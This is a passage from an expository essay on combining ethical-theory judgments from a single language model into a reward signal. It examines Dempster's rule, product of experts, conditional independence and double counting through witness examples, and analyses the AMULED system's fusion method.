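# Are ethical theories independent sources of evidence when one language model voices them all?

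## What is being combined, and why does independence matter?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their actions and reinforcing those that score well. If such a system should also behave ethically, the scores have to reflect some view of right and wrong. Some designers get that view from a language model by asking it to judge an action as a consequentialist would, then as a Kantian would, and so on through several ethical theories. They merge the answers into a single number. Some of the merging formulas are standard in sensor engineering, where each report comes from a separate instrument. It isn't obvious that these formulas still work when every report comes from the same model under a different instruction.

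### Training on another model's scores

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* for each, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A programmer can write the reward by hand for a robot that has to cross a room, for instance minus one for every step. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a considerate way of driving or a good answer to a medical question.

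The usual solution to this is to learn the reward from people. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people compare two outputs at a time and pick the better one, since direct numerical marks tend to be inconsistent. A second model, called the *reward model*, learns to give scores that match those choices. Developers can then train the main system on these scores without a person looking at every output.

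The people who make the comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly give that job to a language model too. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at one to ten dollars or more, and one from a language model at under a cent. After some early debate about whether it worked, AI feedback became the default. A language model can also assign the reward directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes one such method, which first trains a language model as the reward model. That model then reasons about each answer before scoring it, either on its own or against other answers.

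Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from those early debates that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Noise varies from one report to the next and averages out over enough reports. Bias shifts every report in the same direction. Asking the same source again doesn't remove it, and the repeated answers can look reassuringly consistent.

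All these scores and comparisons are *value signals*, meaning numbers or verdicts about how good an action is, used to train or steer an AI system.

### Why designers ask for several ethical theories

A language model can supply an ethical value signal if you simply ask it whether an action is right. The trouble is that "right" means different things in different traditions. Five families of theory come up most often in this work:

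- According to *consequentialism*, the right action is the one with the best results, which for a utilitarian such as John Stuart Mill means the most happiness overall.
- In *deontology*, whose central figure is Immanuel Kant, an action is right if it respects certain duties and rules, such as the duty not to lie.
- In *virtue ethics*, which goes back to Aristotle, the right action is what a person of good character would do.
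- In *care ethics*, which owes much to Carol Gilligan, what matters most is responding to the needs of particular people, above all those who depend on us.
- In *justice-centred ethics*, with John Rawls as the usual reference, an action is right if it treats people fairly and shares out benefits and burdens in a way they could all accept.

These families often agree, but not always. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives the example of a lie that would save someone's life. A utilitarian might tell it. A deontologist who accepts the rule "lying is wrong" might tell the truth even though a person could die. Philosophers haven't settled which theory is correct, so a designer who builds only one into a system may choose the wrong one.

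The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, 2024) defines *moral uncertainty* as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug works is uncertain about a fact, while one who knows everything about the drug and the patient but can't decide whether a comforting lie would be wrong is morally uncertain. Philosophers express this uncertainty with *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1 in each theory. They also argue against simply following the theory with the highest credence. Suppose you have 49% credence that some species of animal has moral standing, and an action would benefit a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. The more probable view, that they lack moral standing, permits the action. Going ahead still looks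 reckless, because the opposing view is nearly as probable and on that view the harm is enormous.

A designer may also include several ethical viewpoints because people and cultures disagree about ethics, and the designer wants to avoid imposing one view on everybody. That is a reason to give each viewpoint some influence, but it isn't by itself a reason to think their agreement makes an answer more likely to be true.

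The easy way to get several viewpoints is to use *theory prompts*, which tell a language model to judge as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist and so on. In *AMULED*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026) merge five such prompts, one for each family above, into a reward, and describe the five as independent "sensors". That description relies heavily on the assumption that the prompts are independent.

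### Two witnesses to an accident

Suppose a car has hit a cyclist, and the question is whether the driver ran a red light. Before any witness speaks, both answers look equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ann, who was standing on the corner, says the light was red. She is 80% reliable, meaning she says "red" 80% of the time when the light is red and 20% of the time when it is green. Her report is four times as likely if the light was red as if it was green, so the odds that it was red rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

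Ben watched from across the street. He is exactly as reliable as Ann, has never spoken to her, and also says "red". His report is again four times as likely if the light was red, so the odds multiply a second time:

$$\frac{P(\text{red} \mid \text{both say red})}{P(\text{green} \mid \text{both say red})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{16}{1}$$

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or 94%. Two mediocre witnesses have produced a fairly confident answer.

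In a second version of the story, Ann and Ben were at home and read about the crash in the same newspaper, whose reporter is right 80% of the time. Ann repeats what she read and says "red". Ben does the same. Once you have heard Ann, you know Ben will say "red" too, whether the light was red or green. His report is equally likely in either case, so it multiplies the odds by 1. They stay at 4 to 1, and the probability stays at 80%. Anyone who still computes 16 to 1 is *double counting*, which means treating one piece of evidence as several because it arrives through several reports.

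What separates the two stories is *conditional independence*. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once you know the true answer, one of them tells you nothing more about the other. Write $A$ for the claim that the light was red, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two reports. The condition is then

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

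Olsson (2003) states it in this form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* and says that the fact "screens off" the testimonies from each other.

Even the two real eyewitnesses are independent only conditional on the colour of the light. If you don't know the colour, you should expect Ben to say "red" half the time before you hear from Ann, and 68% of the time after she says "red". Her report makes a red light more likely, and a red light makes Ben more likely to say "red". Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argue that competent jurors' opinions *ought* to be correlated, because they all respond to the same truth. The harmful correlation is whatever remains after you have accounted for the truth.

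That leftover correlation can arise without copying or even contact. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather puts every juror in a forgiving mood, so they all lean towards "innocent". One juror's verdict then carries information about another's, even when you already know whether the defendant did it. Any influence shared by several sources, other than the truth itself, can produce this correlation.

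Real cases usually lie between the two stories. Suppose Ben is equally likely to have seen the crash himself or to be repeating Ann. If the light was red, the probability that both say "red" is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it was green, the probability is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. The odds that the light was red are therefore 6 to 1, or 86%. This is much closer to the 4 to 1 in the newspaper story than to the 16 to 1 with independent eyewitnesses, so a moderate amount of dependence removes most of the evidence the second witness would have added.

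Independence isn't sufficient either, because agreement only amplifies reliability that the individual reports already have. Olsson proves that if no report changes the probability of the claim on its own, then conditionally independent reports that agree don't change it together. In the accident, a witness who says "red" half the time regardless of the light multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and a hundred such witnesses still multiply them by 1.

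### What changes with five prompts

Suppose five theory prompts take the place of Ann and Ben, all five approve of an action, and each is right 80% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the verdicts are one report phrased five ways, the probability is 80%.

Treating the five answers as independent doesn't change which action they favour, but it matters when they are combined with other evidence or used as a reward. If a human reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, objects to the action, the result depends on how the answers were counted. Counted as independent, they give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour, and the objection lowers those to about 114 to 1. Counted as a single answer, they give odds of 4 to 1, and the objection lowers the probability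 that the action is right from 80% to 31%. If the combined probability becomes the reward, an action at 99.9% earns almost a full point more than its alternative, while an action at 80% earns 0.6 more. A system that has to give up 0.8 points of task performance to take the approved action will learn to take it in the first case but not in the second.

### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether the five prompts are "independent" could mean any of three things:

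- Are the *theories* independent, as philosophy?
- Are one model's *renderings* of the theories independent, as reports?
- Does the *formula* that merges them require independence in the first place?

The question about the theories concerns their content and grounds. Mill and Kant start from different premises, and neither derived his theory from the other's. But the families overlap, and Dubey and colleagues concede that sorting them into distinct clusters may oversimplify how they intersect. Conditional independence, as defined above, also presupposes a true answer that each source is more or less good at detecting, and it is debatable whether a moral theory detects anything the way Ann does.

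Whether the model's five answers are independent is an empirical question about the software. They come from one set of trained parameters and usually from one description of the scene. If the description leaves out a cyclist, the consequentialist answer will omit the harm to the cyclist and the deontological answer will omit the duty towards the cyclist, and both errors will come from the description rather than the theories.

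So whether the theories are independent is a separate question from whether the renderings are. Even if Kant's ethics and Mill's were entirely independent, one model's renderings of them could still share errors. Conversely, two people who hold closely related theories may make unrelated mistakes about what happened in the accident if each investigates it for themselves.

Disagreement between the prompts doesn't show that they are independent either. If Ben reads the same newspaper as Ann and always says the opposite of what it printed, the two never agree, but he adds nothing to what she told you. A model that has learned that deontologists are supposed to object to things could produce disagreement in much the same way.

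For the multiplication to be right, Ann's and Ben's reports have to be independent given the colour of the light. Being independent given the newspaper isn't enough. Similarly, the five answers may well not influence one another given the model and the scene, but this is only the weaker kind of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss this kind, independence conditional on all common causes, and find it the easiest to justify but a poor basis for concluding that a group judges better than one person.

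Not every combination rule uses multiplication. Ecoffet and Lehman consider adding up the theories' rewards, each weighted by its credence, for cases where the theories share a common scale. That sum divides influence among rival theories and doesn't treat their agreement as evidence. Copies that agree don't raise a plain average either: the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, whether Ben saw the crash or read about it. Copies do still pull the average towards themselves when another source disagrees. But the average also stays at 80% when Ann and Ben both saw the crash themselves, and in that case the right answer was 94%.

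## Where do Dempster's rule and the product of experts assume independence?

A rule has to multiply to reach the 94% that Ann and Ben justify as separate eyewitnesses. Two common rules do this. Dempster's rule comes from a theory of evidence that statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and the product of experts comes from machine learning. In the simplest case they are the same formula. Both assume independence at an identifiable step in the algebra.

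### Leaving room for "don't know"

If you give red a probability of 80%, you have to give green 20%, even if nobody has offered a reason to think the light was green. *Dempster–Shafer theory* doesn't require this. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced its mathematics, including a rule for combining sources of information, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

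The theory starts from a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For the traffic light this is {red, green}. A *mass function* $m$ then divides one unit of belief among the non-empty subsets of that set:

$$m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \sum_{A} m(A) = 1.$$

Mass on {red} is the share of belief that the evidence assigns to red. Mass on the whole set {red, green} is the share that the evidence doesn't assign to either answer, which represents "don't know".

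Ann, who is right 80% of the time, would have that record if she saw the light 60% of the time and flipped a coin the other 40%. A report based on a coin flip is no evidence of the light's color, so her report of red puts a mass of 0.6 on {red}, 0.4 on {red, green} and nothing on {green}.

Two further numbers come from the masses. The *belief* in an answer, or in a set of answers, adds up all the mass that implies it. The *plausibility* adds up all the mass that is compatible with it:

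$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

After Ann's report, red has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1, while green has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2018) gives a courtroom example in which evidence of weight $p$ that a suspect is innocent produces belief $p$ in innocence and no belief in guilt. If the court throws that evidence out, belief in innocence falls but belief in guilt doesn't rise. A theory prompt could use "don't know" in the same way when its ethical theory doesn't settle a case.

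### Dempster's rule, step by step

*Dempster's rule* combines two mass functions. It pairs every set in the first with every set in the second, multiplies the two masses, and gives the result to whatever answers the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, such as {red} and {green}. The total mass on these contradictory pairs is the *conflict*, $K$. The rule discards it and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

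$$m_{12}(C) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{A \cap B = C} m_1(A)\, m_2(B), \qquad K = \sum_{A \cap B = \emptyset} m_1(A)\, m_2(B).$$

Suppose Clara, another bystander, says the light was green, and there is a 50% chance that she saw it. Her mass function puts 0.5 on {green} and 0.5 on "don't know". Combining her report with Ann's gives four products:

| | Clara: green (0.5) | Clara: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
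| **Ann: red (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.30 | red, 0.30 |
| **Ann: don't know (0.4)** | green, 0.20 | don't know, 0.20 |

So $K$ is 0.30. Dividing the other three products by 0.70 gives about 0.43 for red, 0.29 for green and 0.29 for "don't know". The belief in red is 43%, and its plausibility is 71%.

Dempster (2007) explains in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* that high conflict can come from evidence properly ruling out impossible answers, or can be a reason to challenge one of the inputs. When $K$ is close to 1, though, the rescaling magnifies whatever small mass survives, and a famous counterexample by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh relies on this.

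### Where the rule needs distinct evidence

Now suppose Ann and Ben both say "red", each with mass 0.6 on red and 0.4 on "don't know". Their reports don't conflict, and we learn nothing from them only if both flipped coins, so the combined mass on "don't know" is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the remaining 0.84 goes to red. George Hooper published this calculation in 1699, long before Dempster. If two witnesses are independently reliable with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the degree of belief in what they both say is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

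Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 assumes that Ann's coin flip has nothing to do with Ben's. In the newspaper story, both reports depend on whether the same reporter saw the light or guessed, so the chance that both are empty is 0.4, not 0.16.

Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule using tables like the one above, with the two mass functions as row and column totals. There are usually many ways to fill in the cells for the same totals. Dempster's rule fills each cell with the product of its row and column totals, which corresponds to independence. For the newspaper story, the right table has 0.6 in the cell where both reports indicate red, 0.4 in the cell where neither report gives any information, and zeros elsewhere. Combining the reports with that table gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as Ann's report alone.

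Dempster and Shafer both stated the requirement in words that leave a lot to judgement. Dempster asks that the sources be "mutually non-compromising". In his book, Shafer asks for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and a set of answers detailed enough to capture how those bodies interact. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he illustrates the second condition with a burglary. One clue suggests an inside job and another suggests a tall burglar. If an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the clue about height depends on whether the burglar was an insider, so the set of answers has to include the stool before anything is multiplied.

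In *Information Fusion using Belief Functions*, Denœux counts non-overlapping random samples from a population as distinct evidence, but not opinions that different people have formed from overlapping experiences. Five answers that one model gives about one scene look much more like those opinions than like separate samples.

*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) states the condition more precisely, in terms of someone betting against the probabilities you have assigned to each source's reliability. Multiplying those probabilities requires two judgements. The first is that learning whether one source was reliable would not help this person bet against your probabilities for the other. The second is that learning what the reports mean, and which combinations contradict each other, would help only by ruling out the contradictory combinations.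 The first judgement fails in the newspaper story, because anyone who learns that Ann's report was a guess can bet with certainty that Ben's was too. Shafer says it is easy to construct cases where the judgements are "clearly wrong", and that existing applications would benefit from checking them systematically.

Critics thought this left too much to intuition. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, reports a common complaint that it can be hard to know when pieces of evidence are independent, or even what independence means here. Kerkvliet and Meester reject the rule altogether because they think it confuses the independence of evidence with the independence of the things the evidence is about. Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has a way to decide whether data are independent.

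Shafer replies to Seidenfeld that Bayesians need the same intuitive judgement, since you can't use the machinery to determine whether it is appropriate to use it. That seems right to me as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone applying either rule, because somebody has to make the judgement in both cases.

Engineers often assume the independence they need. *A New Technique for Combining Multiple Classifiers using The Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2011) argues that belief functions can be independent even when the information behind them is not, and that assuming they are independent therefore justifies Dempster's rule. Such independence is possible in principle, but the possibility is a weak reason to multiply, and assuming independence can't remove an error that two classifiers share.

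### Combining a report with its own copy

A simple test for double counting is whether a rule is *idempotent*, meaning that combining a report with a copy of itself returns the same report ($m * m = m$). A plain average passes this test, but Dempster's rule fails it, because combining two copies of Ann's report raises a belief of 0.6 to 0.84. For overlapping evidence, Denœux (2007) proposed an idempotent alternative, the cautious rule, in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*.

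The mass on "don't know" represents ignorance, but it doesn't protect against double counting. In a paper on how robots build maps from sensor readings, *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), Berlenko and Krinkin prove that when there are two possible answers, this mass shrinks with every informative report. Five copies of Ann's report leave 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, on "don't know" and 0.99 on red, because the rule treats the 40% chance that her report is worthless as five separate chances, one for each copy.

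Copies of the same evidence can even conflict with each other. Combining Ann with Clara left some mass on red and some on green. Combining that result with itself gives a conflict of 0.24, although the two inputs are identical. Cattaneo gives this as a reason the rule is hazardous when independence is doubtful.

### The same step in Bayesian terms

Suppose $N$ sources each give a probability for every possible answer $a$. Write $E_i$ for the evidence behind source $i$, so that its report is $P(a \mid E_i)$. Everyone starts from the same prior $P(a)$, the probability of each answer before any evidence. Bayes' rule says

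$$P(a \mid E_1, \dots, E_N) \propto P(a)\, P(E_1, \dots, E_N \mid a),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". So far this is true of any evidence, however tangled. The next line is where conditional independence comes in:

$$P(E_1, \dots, E_N \mid a) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(E_i \mid a) \qquad \text{(conditional independence)}.$$

The sources report $P(a \mid E_i)$ and not $P(E_i \mid a)$, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other: $P(E_i \mid a) = P(a \mid E_i)\,P(E_i)/P(a)$. The factor $P(E_i)$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears in the rescaling. Substituting the rest gives

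$$P(a \mid E_1, \dots, E_N) \propto P(a)^{1-N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid E_i).$$

The power $1-N$ corrects for double counting the prior. Each of the $N$ reports already contains the prior, so their product contains it $N$ times, and the power removes all but one of those copies.

This correction can be large. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (Eastwood and Yanushkevich, 2020) describes a machine that works 90% of the time, with three sensors that measure its temperature, load and current. After a reading of high temperature, low load and low current, the correct probability that the machine works is 72%. If each sensor reports its own posterior instead of its raw reading, the three reports are 60%, 82% and 97%, and multiplying and rescaling them gives 99.5%. The readings are conditionally independent, so the whole error comes from counting the 90% prior three times.

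This could happen with theory prompts even if the model reasoned about each theory separately. If all five answers start from the same expectation that most actions are acceptable, multiplying them without the correction counts that expectation five times.

### When the two rules are the same

If the prior is uniform, meaning that every answer starts out equally likely, then $P(a)^{1-N}$ is the same for every answer and disappears in the rescaling. What remains is the *product of experts*:

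$$P(a) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(a)}{\sum_b \prod_i p_i(b)},$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that source $i$ gives to answer $a$.

Now go back to Dempster's rule and suppose that nobody puts any mass on "don't know" or on any other set of several answers. Two different single answers have nothing in common, so every pair of them is a contradiction. The only products that survive are those in which both sources name the same answer:

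$$m_{12}(a) = \frac{m_1(a)\, m_2(a)}{\sum_b m_1(b)\, m_2(b)}.$$

The denominator is $1-K$ because it adds up all the mass that isn't contradictory. The result is the product of experts for two sources, and applying the rule repeatedly gives the formula for any number of sources. So with a uniform prior and all mass on single answers, Dempster's rule and the product of experts are the same calculation as the Bayesian posterior for conditionally independent evidence, and they make the same independence assumption.

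In *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, Black (2013) tests this case with two experimenters who both put the probability of heads at 0.25. Dempster's rule combines their reports into 0.1. Black accepts that this may be reasonable if their evidence is independent, but thinks they are more likely to be relying on similar evidence, in which case the result "cannot be acceptable".

Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule can give slightly different answers once there is mass on "don't know". For Ann and Ben, Dempster's rule put 0.84 on red and 0.16 on "don't know". If you split the "don't know" equally between the two answers, red gets 92%, compared with 94% from Bayes' rule. They differ because Dempster's rule keeps the chance that Ann flipped a coin at 40%, while Bayes' rule lowers it to 29% once Ben agrees with her. Berlenko and Krinkin used the same equal split to match the two approaches on single sensor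 readings. The performance of the resulting maps then differed by only 0.001 to 0.022, on scales from 0 to 1. For Ann and Ben, the choice of rule changes the answer by two percentage points, while mistaking the newspaper story for two eyewitnesses changes it by at least twelve.

### Experts trained together and experts multiplied afterwards

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the product of experts around 2000 as a way to build a complicated probability model from several simple ones, called experts. The experts could overlap a great deal without making the combined model inaccurate, because training adjusted them together so that their *product* matched the data.

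For an observed answer $a$, a small change in the parameters $\theta_i$ of expert $i$ changes the log-probability of that answer by

$$\frac{\partial \log P(a)}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial \log p_i(a)}{\partial \theta_i} - \sum_b P(b)\, \frac{\partial \log p_i(b)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The first term raises the probability the expert assigns to what happened, and the second lowers the probability it assigns to what the whole product already predicts. Because $P(b)$ in the second term depends on all the experts, each expert's adjustment depends on the others.

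Suppose two identical experts answer a yes-or-no question where "yes" is right 80% of the time. If you train them separately, each learns to give "yes" a probability of 80%, and their product is 94%. If you train them together, training stops when the product reaches 80%, for instance with each expert at 67%, since odds of 2 to 1 from each multiply to 4 to 1. Neither expert is then well calibrated by itself, but that doesn't matter because only their product is used.

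The formula is the same in both cases, so whether multiplication is safe depends on how the experts were trained. Five theory prompts whose answers a designer multiplies afterwards are like the two experts trained separately, because nothing has adjusted them to make their product accurate. Joint training could in principle fix this, but it would need cases with known answers, which are hard to find for moral questions, and it would correct only for the overlap that appears in those cases.

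### Too confident, or simply wrong

The more obvious harm from double counting is overconfidence. If a source gives an answer probability $p$, the answer's log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Multiplying probabilities and rescaling adds their log-odds, so with a uniform prior, $k$ copies of a report multiply its log-odds by $k$. Enough copies turn even a very weak opinion into a near-certainty. A report of 60% becomes 88% with five copies and 98% with ten.

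Berlenko and Krinkin note that mapping software for robots usually limits the log-odds, with a common default of 10, partly to prevent excessive confidence. But that limit corresponds to a probability of 99.9955%, and eight copies of an 80% reading are enough to reach it, because the software still counts each copy as independent evidence.

The other harm is that double counting can change which answer wins. Suppose there are two possible answers and a uniform prior. Three sources report (0.7, 0.3), meaning 70% for the first answer and 30% for the second. Two others report (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying all five gives

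$$0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 : 0.3^3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.7 : 0.3,$$

so the first answer wins with 70%. But suppose the first three reports are copies of one report, while the other two are independent of it and of each other. Counting the copies once gives

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 : 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.3 : 0.7.$$

The first answer now has only 30%, so the system that counted all five reports would have chosen the wrong one.

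Copying every source the same number of times can't change how the answers rank. With $k$ copies of each source, the score of each answer before rescaling goes from $\prod_i p_i(a)$ to $\left(\prod_i p_i(a)\right)^k$. Raising positive scores to the same power increases the ratios between them but keeps their order. The same is true of Dempster's rule with mass on "don't know" if you rank single answers by plausibility, because the rule multiplies those plausibilities before it rescales.

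If the numbers of copies differ, the combined log-odds for two answers are

$$\sum_i k_i L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the log-odds from source $i$ and $k_i$ is how many times the rule counts it. The $k_i$ act as weights that nobody chose. If all the sources lean the same way, changing the weights only changes the confidence. If they lean in different directions, it can change the sign of the sum, and with it the winner.

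A prior counts as one of these sources. Suppose the prior odds are 10 to 1 that an action is wrong, and one report favours the action by 4 to 1. The odds are still 10 to 4 against it. If you count the report twice, they become 16 to 10 in favour. The answer flips, even though you copied every report equally, because you didn't copy the prior. The human reviewer who objected to the five prompts' verdict was outvoted in the same way.

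With theory prompts, unequal copying seems a more likely problem than equal copying. Three of five prompts might depend on the same guess about whether anyone will get hurt, while the other two depend on whether somebody made a promise and whether the action treats people equally. The five probabilities could be 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 whether or not the first three share that guess, so you can't tell from the numbers alone whether the combined probability should be 70% or 30%.

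## How does one published system turn five ethical prompts into a reward?

Rohit Dubey, Damian Dailisan and Sachit Mahajan of ETH Zürich posted a preprint about a system called AMULED in 2025 and published it in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. They call its five theory prompts independent "sensors" and merge the answers with Dempster's rule, so we can use the system to see what the independence assumption does in practice. They start with an agent that can already do a task, such as driving a simulated car, and train it further to behave ethically as well. A language model provides the feedback for this training, answering once for each of the five families of theory.

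### One model, asked five times

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, a 2025 preprint by Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, prints the prompts in full. Every call goes to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Every call opens with the same system prompt, which describes all five families and 21 theories within them, from classical utilitarianism to Confucian ethics and divine command theory. Next come the same solved examples, and then the same description of the scene.

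The five prompts differ only in one line near the end. It reads "Behave as an agent that assigns the following credence values", followed by 1.0 for the family of theories that the prompt represents and 0.0 for the other four.

Besides facts about the scene, the shared text includes instructions on what to prioritize. In one of the two test worlds, a robot crosses a room full of babies to fetch milk. All five prompts ask the model to decide "with a focus on the immediate impact of each move", especially on the distance to the milk and on whether the move wakes a sleeping baby or calms a crying one. That is close to a consequentialist instruction, and it appears even in the Kantian prompt. In the other world, a driving simulation, all five prompts name avoiding collisions as the primary objective and identify which lanes would cause one. Any agreement among the five answers may therefore come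 from these instructions rather than from the theories.

*An Improved Multi-Source Data Fusion Method Based on the Belief Entropy* (Wang and Xiao, 2019) addresses a typical sensor engineering problem, diagnosing a car that has lost power. Its five sensors sit in different positions and measure air displacement, maximum power, maximum torsion, compression ratio and maximum rotation speed. AMULED instead gives five ethical prompts to one language model, which is more like using a single sensor on five settings.

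After reasoning about the scene, the model gives each action a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer is therefore a mass function with all its mass on single actions. The model can't put mass on "don't know", so if a theory has no view about a case, the model can at best spread its probability evenly across the actions.

### Weighing the five answers

AMULED merges the answers with a method that Fuyuan Xiao published in 2019 for fusing sensor reports. The method builds on *Combining belief functions when evidence conflicts* (Murphy, 2000), which proposed averaging the reports before applying Dempster's rule. Xiao uses a weighted average, in which each report's weight depends on how much it differs from the others and how uncertain it is.

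Both weights use *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a report $m$ spreads its probability:

$$H(m) = -\sum_a m(a) \log m(a).$$

Entropy is 0 when a report gives one action 100%, and it is highest when every action gets the same probability. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between two reports is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

$$D(m_i, m_j) = H\!\left(\frac{m_i + m_j}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(m_i) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(m_j).$$

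It is 0 for identical reports and grows as they move apart. For each report, the method takes the average divergence from the other four, $\bar{D}_i$. The report's *credibility* is proportional to $1/\bar{D}_i$, so a report gets more credibility the closer it is to the rest. The method then multiplies this by an entropy weight, $e^{H(m_i)}$, and rescales the five results to sum to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{H(m_i)} / \bar{D}_i}{\sum_s e^{H(m_s)} / \bar{D}_s}.$$

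Wang and Xiao justify the credibility weight by saying that a report close to the average has the support of most of the others and is therefore more reliable. In their car, one sensor broke when the engine ran too fast. Its report differed far more from the average than the other four did, and it received only 7% of the weight. Giving an outlier less weight makes sense if sensors usually break one at a time. But if four prompts share a mistake and the fifth is right, the fifth is the outlier, and the method reduces its weight.

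Xiao's weighting can protect against one faulty sensor, but it increases the influence of a correlated group, because correlated reports tend to agree and the weighting gives more credibility to reports that agree. Some users expect the opposite. *Quality Evaluation of Rock Mass Using RMR14 Based on Multi-Source Data Fusion* acknowledges that evidence is rarely independent in real work, and applies the weighting to reduce the effect of correlation.

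Xiao (2018), in *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure*, notes that engineers generally assess a sensor's reliability by comparing its readings with the true values over long use. No such record exists for the deontologist prompt, so AMULED relies only on its agreement with the other prompts.

The entropy weight is harder to justify. Wang and Xiao reason that a report with higher entropy contains more information and so deserves more weight. For a choice between two actions, a prompt that results in 50% for each action gets an entropy weight of 2, while a prompt that results in 99% for one action gets 1.06. The even split gets almost twice the weight, although it doesn't help you choose.

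Giving confident sources less weight can help when a broken sensor is overconfident. The broken sensor in the car was the most confident of the five, and the entropy weight reduced its influence more than the credibility weight did. But a prompt can also produce a confident answer for a good reason, such as an action plainly breaking a promise, and the method reduces that prompt's influence in the same way.

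So nobody's credence in the theories affects AMULED's result. In Ecoffet and Lehman's approach, which they tested on trolley problems in a grid world, a theory's influence depends on how likely you think it is to be right. AMULED's prompts include the word "credence", but only to select which theory the model should voice. A theory then has more influence if its answer is close to the others and undecided.

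The credibility formula also fails if all five answers are identical, because every $\bar{D}_i$ is then 0 and the method divides by zero. This could easily happen with one model at temperature 0, for instance if all five prompts put 100% on the same action. A programmer can get around it by giving the reports equal weights, and Wang and Xiao avoid it by using $e^{-D}$ in place of $1/D$. The problem arises because the method was meant for physical instruments, which almost never give exactly the same reading.

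### The average, counted five times

The weighted average gives each action a single probability, $q(a) = \sum_i w_i m_i(a)$. AMULED then combines $q$ with itself by Dempster's rule, four times for five reports, which Dubey and colleagues describe as a way to approximate applying the rule to the original five. Without this step, identical reports wouldn't add confidence, because their average is the same as each report.

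Since all the mass is on single actions, the rule works as a product of experts here, and combining $q$ with itself once gives

$$\frac{q(a)^2}{\sum_b q(b)^2}.$$

Combining this with $q$ again raises the power to 3. After four combinations the power is 5, so the reward for an action is

$$r(a) = \frac{q(a)^5}{\sum_b q(b)^5}.$$

Suppose the weighted average for three actions is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about (0.92, 0.07, 0.01). The first action rises from 50% to about 92%.

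This is the same calculation we would use for five independent eyewitnesses who all reported (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Averaging avoids double counting, but combining the average with itself reintroduces it. If every prompt gives an action a probability of 80%, the resulting odds are again 1,024 to 1, as they were for five independent witnesses who were each right 80% of the time.

The result can even be more confident than independence would justify. Suppose four prompts give braking 80% and swerving 20%, and the fifth gives the reverse. If the five were independent and started from a uniform prior, the odds for braking would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1. In AMULED, each of the four agreeing prompts has an average divergence one quarter as large as the dissenter's. The entropies are all equal, so the agreeing prompts get a weight of 4/17 each and the dissenter gets 1/17. The weighted average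 is then 13/17 for braking and 4/17 for swerving, and the odds are

$$\left(\frac{13}{4}\right)^5 \approx 363 \text{ to } 1.$$

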